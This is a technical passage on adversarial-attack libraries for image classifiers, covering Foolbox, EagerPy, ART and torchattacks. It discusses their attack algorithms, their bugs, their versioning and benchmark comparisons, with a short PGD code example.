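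Foolbox also has a stricter rule for version numbers, which take the form MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH. MAJOR follows ordinary semantic versioning. MINOR goes up when a release adds functions or makes any compatible change that can affect benchmark results, and PATCH goes up for bug fixes that cannot affect them. Two robustness figures are therefore comparable only if their MAJOR and MINOR numbers match. Under this rule, CleverHans would have had to release its correction to PGD's ε argument as 3.1.0 instead of 3.0.1.

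The developers did not always follow this rule. The release notes on Ecosyste.ms show that version 2.1.0 fixed a serious bug in one attack and version 2.3.0 corrected the settings of Carlini and Wagner's attack, both with a new MINOR number as the rule requires. But 3.0.2 and 3.0.3 each fixed a bug in the Brendel-Bethge attack, and 3.3.1 included a fix, described in the notes as serious, to an attack that adds salt-and-pepper noise. Version 3.3.2 introduced a variant of PGD that was supposed to use the Adam optimiser but didn't, and 3.3.3 corrected this. None of these releases seems guaranteed to leave benchmark results unchanged, so a careful author should give all three parts of the version number.

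### The Boundary Attack

Most attacks need gradients, or at least class scores from which to estimate them. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack that uses nothing but the model's final label. Their Boundary Attack also reverses the usual direction of travel. It starts from an image that already fools the model and moves towards the original:

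1. Draw random pixel values until the model gives the image a wrong label. For a targeted attack, start from a real image of the target class instead.
2. Take a random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original constant.
3. Run the model. If the image is no longer adversarial, discard the step and draw another. If it still is, move it slightly towards the original and run the model again, keeping the move only if the image remains adversarial.
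4. Adjust the sizes of both kinds of step and return to step 2. Stop when the steps towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

Step 4 adjusts the length of the sideways steps based on how many of them stay adversarial. If the boundary is nearly flat around the current point, a random sideways step is about equally likely to land on either side, so roughly half should stay adversarial. If far fewer do, the boundary curves within the length of a step, and the attack shortens the steps. If half or more do, it lengthens them.

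The Boundary Attack works surprisingly well for such a crude method. On a CIFAR-10 network, its median change was about 14% smaller in L2 than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which ran at its default settings with full access to the gradients. On MNIST, it was about 28% larger. But the Boundary Attack needs far more queries (forward and backward passes through the model). On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, it used 1.2 million forward passes per image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes.

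Brendel and colleagues also tried the Boundary Attack on defensive distillation, a defence that had defeated earlier attacks by masking the network's gradients. FGSM failed completely against it. The Boundary Attack succeeded, but needed changes about 8% larger than on the undistilled network for MNIST and about 50% larger for CIFAR-10. They call the sizes "fairly similar" and conclude that distillation adds no significant robustness. That reading is slightly generous for CIFAR-10, though the changes remained tiny.

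Ten runs of the attack on one image ended at two different adversarial images, at similar distances from the original. So even an attack unaffected by gradient masking may stop at a local minimum.

### The Brendel-Bethge attack

Over a million passes per image is too many for routine testing. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) introduced an attack that still walks along the boundary but uses gradients to choose the direction. They reasoned that gradients are most likely to be reliable near the boundary, whereas PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack start near the original image, where a defence may have flattened the gradients.

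The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from the dataset image nearest to the original, by L2 distance, that the model labels differently. It runs up to ten rounds of binary search between the two images to find a point $\tilde{x}$ on the boundary, then repeats two operations.

The attack first computes $a(\tilde{x})$, the model's log-probability for the correct label minus its highest log-probability for any other label. This gap is positive where the model is correct and zero on the decision boundary. Its gradient $b$ is perpendicular to the boundary, so it gives the attack the boundary's local orientation.

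It then picks the step $\delta$ that brings the image as close as possible to the original $x$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert x - (\tilde{x}+\delta)\rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad a(\tilde{x}) + b\cdot\delta = 0, \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 \le r, \quad 0 \le \tilde{x}+\delta \le 1.$$

The first condition keeps the new point on the estimated boundary. The second limits the step length, because the boundary is only roughly flat and the estimate gets worse with distance. The third keeps every pixel value in the valid range. For a linear classifier the estimate is exact, and a single step with a large enough $r$ would reach the true minimum. The attack has versions for the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

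The limit $r$ is the only setting that needs choosing. Changing it by a factor of 100 in either direction altered performance by less than 15%, while changing the equivalent setting in Carlini and Wagner's attack by a factor of 10 reduced performance by almost 50%. The L2 version got close to its final result after about 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini and Wagner's often needed several hundred.

Brendel and colleagues compared the attacks on six models, trying up to 96 combinations of settings for each competing attack. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes, the median L2 change needed to fool the model was 1.15 with the new attack and 3.24 with Carlini and Wagner's. At an L∞ budget of 0.33, the same network kept 49.1% accuracy under the new attack and 60.1% under PGD. The advantage depended heavily on the model. On the equivalent CIFAR-10 network,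 accuracy under L∞ attack was 57.0% with the new method and 57.1% with PGD.

According to Rauber and colleagues, Foolbox holds the reference implementations of both boundary attacks, and one of the attacks' inventors maintained the library for years. The code still had errors. Besides the two patch releases already mentioned, version 3.3.0 included further fixes to the Brendel-Bethge attack, made by Brendel. Anyone who had checked another implementation against the earlier code would have been comparing it with a version that contained those bugs.

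### The re-evaluation of a robust MNIST network

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was the most respected defence of its time. They had reported its accuracy under L∞ attack and a median L2 distance above 5. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) retested the published network with a wide range of attacks from Foolbox 1.3, keeping the smallest change that fooled it for each image.

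The L∞ claim held up. All the L∞ attacks together left 88% accuracy at 0.3, close to the earlier result under PGD. The L2 figure did not:

| Attack on Mądry and colleagues' network | Median L2 change | Accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 9.0 | 91% |
| Basic Iterative Method (L2) | 4.8 | 88% |
| Pointwise Attack | 1.9 | 71% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.4 | 37% |
| All L2 attacks, smallest per image | 1.4 | 35% |

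DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest boundary of a linear approximation to the model, and the Basic Iterative Method both follow gradients. The other two attacks, including the Boundary Attack, use only the model's final label. The network would have looked strongly robust in L2 without the Boundary Attack, which brought the median L2 perturbation down to 1.4, barely better than the 1.1 of an ordinary, undefended network.

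DeepFool's median L2 distance of 9.0 was suspiciously high. Carlini and colleagues note that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. A median of 9.0 would mean that fooling the network takes at least as much change as replacing the digit with a different one.

The network did worse under L0 than an undefended one. Schott and colleagues wrote the Pointwise Attack for this norm. It adds black and white specks until the model makes a mistake, then restores each altered pixel it can while keeping the image misclassified. Changing four pixels fooled the network on half the images, and changing twelve reduced its accuracy to 0%. Fooling the undefended network on half the images took nine pixels.

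These results show that L∞ training had not produced the strong L2 robustness suggested by the earlier figure of more than 5. They don't refute the defence, which claimed robustness only within its L∞ budget. Schott and colleagues were promoting a competing defence, so they had a strong reason to look for weaknesses in this one. But an adversarial example is easy to check, and the later Brendel-Bethge attack lowered the median further, from 1.4 to 1.15.

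### What the typical distance leaves out

The average smallest change can make a fragile model look as good as a robust one. Suppose fooling one model takes a change of 1.0 on each of four images, while fooling another takes 0.1 on three of them and 3.7 on the fourth. Both average 1.0, but if changes are limited to 0.5, the first model keeps 100% accuracy and the second keeps 25%.

The mean also can't be computed when an attack fails, because there is no distance to average. Schott and colleagues count a failed attack as an infinite distance, count an image the model already gets wrong as zero, and report the median. The median is robust to outliers, but it doesn't show how small a change fools the model on the most vulnerable half of the images. For example, the median is 2.0 if 51% of images need a change of 2.0 and the other 49% need only 0.01.

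They preferred the median partly because a fixed budget can arbitrarily favour one model. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 88% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3, the budget used in its training, while a version of the competing defence kept 77%. At 0.35 the competitor would have been well ahead. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to the median, which is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, and 50% is just as arbitrary a choice. Plotting accuracy against the size of the change avoids having to choose either. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image.

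A curve still depends on which attacks were run. One network's estimated L2 robustness fell from above 5 to 1.4 and then to 1.15 as people tried new attacks. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, found the same problem using an attack that exploits the structure of ReLU networks and does not use gradient descent. It matched PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack on some models and left significantly lower robust accuracy on others. "All attacks in Foolbox" also means different things in different releases, because PGD with a random start was added in version 1.2.0 and the library's own implementation of Carlini and Wagner's attack in 1.6.0.

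A new attack may find smaller changes that fool a model, and only a proof can limit how much smaller. Schott and colleagues derived a lower bound for their own defence that averages 0.69 in L2, assuming that an optimisation inside the model finds its true optimum. The smallest changes that their attacks found had a median of 2.3. A mean and a median are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough that a stronger attack could find much smaller changes.

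## Foolbox 3 and EagerPy: one attack code for several frameworks

The first version of Foolbox was slow, which was a problem because its developers advise running as many attacks as possible. It passed every image and gradient through NumPy, Python's standard numerical array library. Every major framework can exchange data with NumPy, so one version of each attack worked with all of them. But NumPy stores arrays in main memory and calculates on the CPU, while neural networks usually run on a GPU, a processor with its own memory. At each step of an attack, the computer had to copy the image to the GPU, run the network, copy the result back and calculate the next step on the CPU.

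An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 0.6 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. The Boundary Attack made 1.2 million forward passes per image, so copying the input to the GPU for each pass would move about 720 gigabytes in total.

Handling one image at a time also wasted GPU capacity, because a GPU gets its speed from doing many calculations at once. A 50-step attack on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes 500,000 calls to the model if each call handles one image, but 5,000 if each handles a hundred. Foolbox 2 added batch support to almost all attacks, but it still used NumPy.

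The obvious alternative was native code, which uses a framework's own operations and leaves the data on the GPU. This normally means writing each attack once per framework, as CleverHans did in version 4, and then correcting each copy separately. Foolbox's developers wanted native speed from a single copy, so they wrote a second library, EagerPy (Rauber, Bethge and Brendel, 2020), and in 2020 they rebuilt Foolbox on top of it as version 3, also known as Foolbox Native.

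### How EagerPy wraps a tensor

PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 both run each operation immediately, but a program written for one doesn't work in the other. Some differences are only in naming, such as `sum` and `dim` in PyTorch, which are `reduce_sum` and `axis` in TensorFlow. Gradient code is harder to translate because the steps differ. A PyTorch user marks the input, runs the model, calls `backward()` and reads the gradient from the input, then resets it before the next step. A TensorFlow user runs the model inside a `GradientTape`, which records the operations, then gets the gradient from the tape. JAX takes a function and returns another function that computes the gradient.

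EagerPy hides these differences behind one type of object. Each framework stores numbers in its own kind of array, usually called a tensor, and EagerPy handles it in three stages:

1. `ep.astensor(x)` wraps the native tensor in an EagerPy tensor. The wrapper only holds a reference to the original, so nothing moves between the GPU and the CPU.
2. Every operation on the wrapper calls the matching operation in the framework that the tensor came from.
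3. `.raw` returns the native tensor, which the user's other code can handle as usual.

For example, `x.square().sum().sqrt()` computes the Euclidean length of a tensor in any of the four frameworks. For the input (1, 2, 3), EagerPy's documentation gives 3.7416575 in TensorFlow and JAX, but 3.7416573867739413 in NumPy, which uses 64-bit numbers by default. The results differ slightly because each framework still does its own arithmetic. The difference is far too small to matter for most images, though it could change the label of an image almost exactly on the decision boundary.

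EagerPy takes its approach to gradients from JAX and reimplements it for PyTorch and TensorFlow. The user writes the loss as a function and passes it to `ep.value_and_grad`, which returns the loss and its gradient. If the loss is the sum of squares, the input (1, 2, 3) gives a loss of 14 and a gradient of (2, 4, 6). NumPy can't compute gradients automatically, so a NumPy model is useful only for attacks that don't need them.

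### PGD in EagerPy

The following function is a short version of the L∞ PGD attack, written with EagerPy operations. `model` is a network in a Foolbox wrapper, and pixel values run from 0 to 1.

```python
import eagerpy as ep

def pgd(model, images, labels, eps, step, steps):
    (x0, y), restore_type = ep.astensors_(images, labels)  # 1

    def loss_fn(x):
        return ep.crossentropy(model(x), y).sum()          # 2

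    x = x0 + ep.uniform(x0, x0.shape, -eps, eps)           # 3
    x = ep.clip(x, 0, 1)                                   # 4

    for _ in range(steps):
        _, grad = ep.value_and_grad(loss_fn, x)            # 5
        x = x + step * grad.sign()                         # 6
        x = x0 + ep.clip(x - x0, -eps, eps)                # 7
        x = ep.clip(x, 0, 1)                               # 8

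    return restore_type(x)                                 # 9
```

1. Wrap the images and labels. The underscore in `astensors_` means that EagerPy also returns a function, `restore_type`, for undoing the wrapping at the end.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss of each image and add the losses up, because EagerPy differentiates a single number.
3. Add random noise of up to ε to every pixel. This is the random start.
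4. Reset any pixel that the noise has pushed below 0 or above 1.
5. Get the gradient of the loss for the whole batch. The underscore discards the loss itself, which the attack doesn't need.
6. Move every pixel by one step along the sign of its gradient.
7. Project back into the budget. If a pixel started at 0.50, ε is 0.03 and the pixel has reached 0.54, the change of 0.04 shrinks to 0.03 and the pixel returns to 0.53.
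8. Clip to the valid range again. A pixel that started at 0.99 could otherwise reach 1.02.
9. Return the images in the type in which they arrived. A PyTorch user gets PyTorch tensors, and a programmer who passed in EagerPy tensors gets those back.

None of this code is specific to one framework, so a correction to the attack reaches PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX users at the same time. Like CleverHans's PGD, though, this short version returns the last point it reached, even if an earlier one fooled the model.

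Adding up the losses in line 2 is safe only if each image's loss depends on that image alone. That condition fails when a PyTorch network is in training mode and uses batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each image using averages over the whole batch. Training mode also makes dropout layers switch off random units. Foolbox's PyTorch wrapper originally warned about training mode once. From version 2.3.0 it warned every time, according to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms.

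### Evidence on speed

Rauber and colleagues write that EagerPy adds virtually no computational overhead, but the EagerPy paper contains no timings. The claim is plausible because the wrapper adds only a little Python work to each operation, and that work doesn't grow with the size of the tensor. The overhead should be negligible next to a pass through a large network, but it could matter more for a tiny one, where the calculation itself takes very little time.

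The evidence that Foolbox itself got faster is also limited. In the README, Rauber and colleagues call version 3 "much faster" than versions 1 and 2 and refer readers to a basic performance comparison added in version 3.2.0, but they give no figure there. Version 3 removed the copying, so an improvement over version 1 is almost certain. The size of the speedup would depend on the attack, the network, the batch size and the GPU, so anyone planning a large evaluation would do better to time a small run first.

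### What the rewrite changed for users

The example script *single_attack_pytorch_resnet18.py* in Foolbox's GitHub repository uses PGD to attack ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier. It wraps the network in a `PyTorchModel`. The `bounds` setting gives the legal range of pixel values, here 0 to 1, and `preprocessing` gives the mean to subtract from each colour channel and the standard deviation to divide by, as the network requires. Because the wrapper does this normalisation inside the model, the attack works on ordinary pixels, and ε keeps its usual meaning as the limit on the size of the perturbation.

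Users who move from version 1 need to check their budgets, because the first Foolbox measured distances relative to the legal range. In a TensorFlow example for the Foolbox Native prototype, by contrast, Rauber and colleagues wrap a model that takes pixels from 0 to 255 and multiply ε by 255. Without that multiplication, the attack would run with a far smaller budget than intended. The `transform_bounds` method, listed in Foolbox's reference manual, converts a wrapped model to another range and adjusts the preprocessing, so an evaluator can put all models on the same scale.

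The script then attacks 16 images at 13 budgets, from 0 to 1, in a single call. That call runs PGD 13 times, whereas it would run a minimum-norm attack only once, according to Foolbox's contributor guide, *Adding Adversarial Attacks*.

The budgets in the script also allow some of the sanity checks from the 2019 guidelines. At a budget of 0, robust accuracy should equal normal accuracy. At 0.5 and above, it should be no better than chance. If it is better than chance, the attack has failed.

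Each call returns three things:

- The raw images are whatever the attack produced, and their changes may exceed the budget.
- The clipped images are the same images with each change cut down to fit the budget. Some of them may no longer fool the model.
- The success table has a row for each budget and a column for each image, with true where the attack produced an adversarial example within the budget.

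Suppose a minimum-norm attack finds an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 0.8, and the budget is 0.5. The raw image fools the model but exceeds the budget. The clipped image is within the budget but probably doesn't fool the model, in which case the success table records false. Measuring accuracy on the raw images would make the model look less robust than it is, and the result would no longer be an upper bound on robust accuracy. The example script computes robust accuracy from the success table, then runs the model again on the clipped images and prints the size of each change. This second check confirms the successes, but it can't show whether the attack missed other adversarial examples.

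In Foolbox 2, an attack returned only images that it had verified as adversarial. If it failed, it returned an image filled with NaN ("not a number"), according to that version's PyPI description, *Python toolbox to create adversarial examples that fool neural networks*. A network usually turns NaN into meaningless scores, so an evaluator who measured accuracy on the returned images could count most failures as successes. The prototype of version 3 dropped the guarantee and left users to check the images. The success table in version 3 does this check for them and keeps failures visible.

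Foolbox 3 also has a `repeat` method for random restarts, which runs an attack several times and keeps the best result for each image. The default step size scales with the budget. According to Foolbox's manual, L∞ PGD takes 40 steps of ε/30, so it can cover 1.33 times the budget. This prevents the failure of the ten-step run on the linear classifier, which stopped halfway, but the default attack can still be too weak. At a budget of 0.3, the defaults are 40 steps of 0.01, and Mosbach and colleagues' logit-pairing model kept 70.6% accuracy under those settings.

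The rewrite left Foolbox 3 without wrappers for Theano, Lasagne or MXNet, which the first version supported. Some attacks were also missing for a long time. The Pointwise Attack returned only in version 3.3.2, about two years after 3.0.0. Tests with this attack had shown that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was less robust to L0 perturbations than an undefended one. An evaluator who ran every attack in Foolbox 3.0.0 would therefore have tested L0 robustness less completely than Schott and colleagues did in 2018.

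### How the developers check the code

Foolbox and EagerPy both use type annotations, which specify what kind of value a function takes and returns. Python ignores them when it runs a program, but a tool called Mypy can check them beforehand and flag contradictions, such as a function that returns a native tensor where the rest of the code expects an EagerPy tensor. Mypy doesn't check whether the numbers in the tensor are right.

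EagerPy's tests also run the same operations in each framework and check that the results agree. For instance, the tests should fail if `clip` treats its limits differently in JAX and PyTorch. They run on every proposed change, and the developers accept only changes that pass. The Foolbox developers have also checked gradients numerically since version 0.9.0. They change the input slightly, measure how much the loss changes and compare the slope with the computed gradient.

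If a programmer types a minus instead of a plus in line 6 of the PGD function, the attack lowers the loss and makes the model more confident in the right answer. Mypy reports no error because the types haven't changed. The gradient is still correct, and every framework gives the same result because they all run the same faulty line. A test that checks whether the attack lowers an ordinary network's accuracy would catch the mistake.

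That test would miss some errors too. In version 3.3.2, the PGD variant that was supposed to use Adam never did, but it presumably still fooled ordinary networks, since plain PGD does so easily. To find the error, a developer would have had to compare the attack with another implementation step by step, or test it on a model where Adam makes a difference.

The main weakness of having a single copy of each attack is that Foolbox 3 has no second version to compare it with, like the one that exposed the SPSA error in CleverHans, and a bug affects the users of all frameworks at once. A single copy still seems worthwhile, because CleverHans's copies often went uncorrected, but it makes comparisons with other libraries more important.

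Two outside reviewers examined Foolbox Native for the *Journal of Open Source Software*, which reviews a program along with a short paper about it. The journal published the paper on 27 September 2020, seven weeks after Rauber and colleagues submitted it. Later releases still had to fix several attacks, including the salt-and-pepper attack and DDN, a minimum-norm attack for L2. The release notes credit Maura Pintor, lead author on *Indicators of Attack Failure*, with help on both of those fixes.

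### Releases and maintenance in 2026

At the start of December 2026, the latest version of Foolbox on PyPI was 3.3.4, from the first half of 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *JOSS* page on Foolbox showed no commits in the year to June 2026 and 29 open issues. Jonas Rauber made about 70% of the 1,437 commits, but Roland Zimmermann has published every release since 3.3.2. People still use Foolbox much more than CleverHans. Foolbox had 13,827 PyPI downloads in a month, while CleverHans had about 200 a week.

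In April 2026, the package repository conda-forge still offered Foolbox 3.3.1 rather than the latest version. Version 3.3.1 lacks the Pointwise Attack and a correction to HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's predicted labels. It also lacks a check, added in 3.3.3, that input images are within the model's declared bounds. The check catches images on a 0 to 255 scale when the wrapper expects 0 to 1, but not the reverse, because values between 0 and 1 are also within the 0 to 255 range.

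EagerPy has been inactive for longer. Rauber and colleagues wrote in 2020 that its role in Foolbox would ensure continuous development, but most of its releases had already come out by then. Piwheels' *eagerpy*, a page on a site that distributes Python packages for small computers, lists 42 releases up to March 2020 and three since, the last being 0.30.0 on 8 August 2021. Ecosyste.ms' *EagerPy* page dates the last update of the repository to March 2023. Foolbox requires version 0.30.0 or later, so every current installation of Foolbox 3.3.4 depends on EagerPy code from 2021. Debian's *eagerpy* page shows that the Linux distribution still carries the same version, including in its development branch.

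The Foolbox README lists PyTorch 1.10.1, TensorFlow 2.6.3 and NumPy 1.18.1 as the tested versions, and EagerPy's lists even older ones, such as PyTorch 1.4.0. PyTorch has since reached version 2, and Debian reported in late 2026 that NumPy had reached 2.5.5. Foolbox's developers say that newer versions should generally work, and they may well for common attacks, but the published tests don't cover them. The safest option is to install the tested versions in a separate environment. If the model needs a newer framework, the evaluator can run the same attack on a small network in both environments and compare the results before relying on the new one.

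## The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and torchattacks: breadth against simplicity

Foolbox handles one kind of attack, small changes to the input of a trained neural network. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM launched in April 2018, covers several kinds of attack on almost any type of machine learning model, and also includes defences. Hoki Kim of Seoul National University created torchattacks, a narrower and simpler library that works only with PyTorch and can run an attack in two lines of code. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) counted 74 attacks and 37 defences in ART, and 34 attacks and no defences in torchattacks.

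### From IBM to a defence research programme

ART started as a tool for image recognition. IBM Research's blog post *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, from the project's first year, lists TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch and MXNet as the supported frameworks. Version 1.0, released in 2019, added support for older kinds of model, such as decision trees, and for tabular data, which companies often have more of than images. IBM gave the project to LF AI & Data, part of the Linux Foundation, in June 2020. It became a "graduated" project, the foundation's label for a mature one, in February 2022.

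ART also became part of GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. GARD aimed to develop defences that work against broad categories of attack, and to test them in more realistic scenarios than researchers normally used. In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced the public release of the programme's tools, which came from researchers at IBM, Two Six Technologies, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*) that the programme had taken IBM's existing library and "made it better".

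The main new tool was Armory, a platform for repeatable evaluations of defences. According to ExecutiveGov (2021), Armory uses ART for attacks and for connecting to models, and MITRE supplied datasets and scenarios. Armory can make sure two defences face the same attack under the same conditions, but if ART's version of that attack has a bug, both results will be wrong.

The original Armory is now only for GARD participants. Its README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, directs everyone else to its successor, armory-library. The US defence department's AI testing programme also has HEART, a small selection of ART's tools with extra guides and a graphical interface.

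### One wrapper for many kinds of model

Like Foolbox, ART wraps a model in an object that gives every attack the same way to use it. But ART can't assume that the model has gradients, because a random forest, for instance, has none. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, describe a set of classes that each add something an attack might need:

- `Classifier` returns predictions, which is enough for the Boundary Attack.
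- `ClassifierGradients` adds gradients of the loss and of the class scores, which PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack require.
- `ClassifierNeuralNetwork` adds access to the values inside the network's layers.
- `ClassifierDecisionTree` adds the trees themselves, for attacks that exploit their structure.

The wrapper for a PyTorch network combines the first three. A user who has only a Python function that returns predictions can wrap it too and run any attack that needs only predictions. Version 1.3.0 replaced the classifiers with more general "estimators", which also cover tasks such as object detection.

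These estimators let ART test models against the four kinds of threat that IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* defines. Evasion attacks, the only kind in Foolbox and torchattacks, change the input to a trained model. Poisoning attacks tamper with the training data. Extraction attacks copy a model by sending it queries, and inference attacks recover private information about the training data. A bank could wrap its credit-scoring model once and then test whether applicants can fool it, whether a competitor can copy it, and whether it leaks details about past customers.

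The wrapper can also include a defence that filters each input. ART then computes gradients through the filter or approximates them. Since version 1.5.0, ART has used BPDA with the identity function by default for filters that aren't written in the model's own framework. A user therefore gets a simple adaptive attack without writing one.

The identity is a poor approximation for some defences, though. With thermometer encoding, the gradient for the encoded values has a different shape from the image. ART's version of this defence had several bugs until version 1.3.0, which corrected the encoding and converted its gradients back to pixels. Anyone who evaluated thermometer encoding with an earlier release was not testing the published defence.

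### The cost of breadth

ART originally ran its attacks in NumPy and was slow for the same reason as the first Foolbox. Version 1.3.0 added separate versions of PGD for PyTorch and TensorFlow 2, and kept the NumPy version for everything else. The release notes republished by Safety CLI list speed and accuracy as reasons for the change. Another reason was that an attack's inventors could now contribute their original code without translating it into NumPy.

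The developers then had three copies of PGD to keep consistent. The NumPy version worked on a copy of the input, which protected the original images if a model unexpectedly overwrote them. The other two versions lacked this protection until 1.5.1, and they also calculated the logged success rate with the wrong labels until 1.5.2. An evaluator who took the success rate from the log could have reported a wrong figure even though the adversarial images were correct.

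Some of ART's attacks also differ from the published ones on purpose. The Jacobian Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) is designed to change as few pixel values as possible. It alters two at a time, choosing the pair that most increases the target class's probability and most reduces the others'. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore about 4.7 million pairs. But class probabilities add up to 1, so any increase for the target equals the combined decrease for the other classes. The best pair is therefore the two values with the largest gradients for the target class, and ART can find it without comparing all the pairs. IBM Research writes that JSMA was too slow for high-resolution images with many classes before this improvement.

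The shortcut works only if the attack uses probabilities. Nicolae and colleagues note that other implementations appear to use logits, which don't have a fixed sum. Two implementations of JSMA can therefore pick different pixels even if neither has a bug.

ART's version of Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack differs more from the original, which looks for a small change without a fixed budget. ART's version takes ε as a setting and looks for an adversarial example within it. Nicolae and colleagues explain that the original needs more computation and doesn't guarantee that the change stays below ε. Their reason is sensible, but the modification turns a minimum-norm attack into a fixed-budget attack with the same name. ART's L2 version also replaces the Adam optimiser with gradient descent that searches for a good step size at each iteration. If a paper names only "Carlini and Wagner's attack",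 readers can't tell which of these versions it used. A later benchmark, AttackBench, gave ART's version of one attack a low ranking.

The same problem affects AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that many researchers use as a standard test. The torchattacks version includes FAB, as the original does. When ART added AutoAttack in version 1.3.0, its default set had DeepFool instead.

### Errors in ART's attacks

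ART's unusually detailed release notes record many bugs that made an attack do the wrong thing but still finish normally. The examples below come from the notes for versions 1.5 to 1.6.1, as republished by Safety CLI.

| Attack | Error | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| PixelThreshold | One of its search methods ran for 1 iteration, whatever number the user had set | 1.5.1 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | It did not correctly recognise successful steps | 1.5.2 |
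| Boundary Attack, targeted | It tested the opposite of the intended condition while sampling | 1.6.0 |
| DPatch | It calculated every gradient with the initial patch instead of the updated one | 1.6.1 |
| ElasticNet (EAD) | It ignored the setting for how confidently the model should be wrong | 1.6.1 |

Most of these errors probably made the attack weaker and the model look more robust, but the notes don't show by how much. Version 1.11.1 corrected EAD again, this time changing how its learning rate falls during the attack, according to Safety CLI.

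A change to PGD in version 1.5.0 matters more because so many papers rely on that attack. When a user asked for random restarts, earlier versions of ART kept only the images from the most successful one. If the first restart fooled a model on images 1 and 2 out of four, and the second fooled it on image 3, the old code would return the first restart's results, leaving a robust accuracy of 50%. The new code keeps every success, which lowers the figure to 25%. Foolbox's developers recommend the same rule for combining different attacks.

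In version 1.5.0, ART's developers changed its Boundary Attack to match the reference implementation, after which it converged faster and found smaller changes to the image. They also fixed an error in the Wasserstein attack, which measures a change by how far brightness has to move across the image. Comparing that attack with its reference implementation would not have revealed the error because, according to the release notes, both contained it.

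ART 1.6.0 made PGD and FGSM replace any NaN in the gradient with zero. Before that, a numerical failure late in a long run could waste the whole run. But an L∞ attack then stops moving the affected pixels, as FGSM did on saturated networks. ART logs a warning when this happens, but an evaluator who overlooks it could mistake a numerical failure for robustness.

### An attack that works like a function

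With torchattacks, a user creates an attack with the model and a few settings, then calls it on images and labels as if it were a function:

```python
attack = torchattacks.PGD(model, eps=8/255, alpha=2/255, steps=10)
adv_images = attack(images, labels)
```

Here `alpha` is the step size. The two main conditions in *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020) are that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and that the model returns one score per class for each image. The library runs entirely in PyTorch, so it doesn't need a wrapper for other frameworks or a NumPy version of each attack.

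Kim gives the formula for each attack next to a short code example, so readers can easily check what the library is supposed to do. But some of the examples would make poor tests. The one for L2 PGD sets a budget of 1.0 but takes two steps of 0.2 with no random start, so the attack can move at most 0.4. Another gives L2 PGD a budget of 0.3 and seven steps of 0.01, which can move it at most 0.07 from its starting point. Kim presumably chose small numbers to illustrate the syntax, but people copy examples. The defaults in the later Torchattacks documentation are more sensible. BIM, which is PGD without the random start, takes ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, so its steps add up to 2.5 times the budget.

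The second of those L2 examples uses `MultiAttack`, which combines several attacks, to pair L∞ PGD at 8/255 with L2 PGD at 0.3. A model has to resist both attacks, so the result isn't comparable with robust accuracy under either budget alone. To test one threat model more thoroughly, all the attacks in the combination should use the same norm and ε.

The same abbreviation can also refer to different attacks. In Kim's paper, "APGD" means averaged PGD, which applies EoT to randomised models and has the class name `EOTPGD`. In *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch*, a later description of the library on PyPI, it means Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. Authors can avoid the ambiguity by giving the library's version and the full class name.

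According to the PyPI description, some GPU operations can give slightly different results each time even with a fixed random seed, so users who need identical adversarial images should switch on PyTorch's deterministic mode. This makes a run repeatable but doesn't make the attack stronger. PGD in both torchattacks and ART returned the last point it reached, as it did in CleverHans, and would still do so in deterministic mode.

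The description shows how to wrap two attacks that torchattacks lacks, ART's JSMA and Foolbox's Brendel-Bethge attack, so that users can call them in the same way as its built-in attacks.

### A comparison with Foolbox and ART

The torchattacks developers compared their library with the other two on the first 50 test images of CIFAR-10, using an RTX 2080 graphics card and version 1.12.3 of torchattacks. They took three models from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attack. PyPI's description gives the robust accuracy and the running time for each. These are the results for the model labelled Wong2020:

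| Attack | torchattacks | Foolbox | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ | 48% (15 ms) | 48% (34 ms) | 48% (50 ms) |
| PGD, L∞ | 44% (156 ms) | 44% (249 ms) | 44% (495 ms) |
| PGD, L2 | 68% (166 ms) | 68% (267 ms) | 68% (470 ms) |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 14% (4.4 s) | 32% (4.5 s) | 24% (71.6 s) |

For both FGSM and PGD, all three libraries gave identical accuracies on the other two models as well. This is reassuring, but with only 50 images, each worth two percentage points, a small difference between implementations could easily go unnoticed. Across the three models, torchattacks ran PGD 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as ART. Its lead over Foolbox was smaller, and Foolbox's times also include measuring the model's accuracy.

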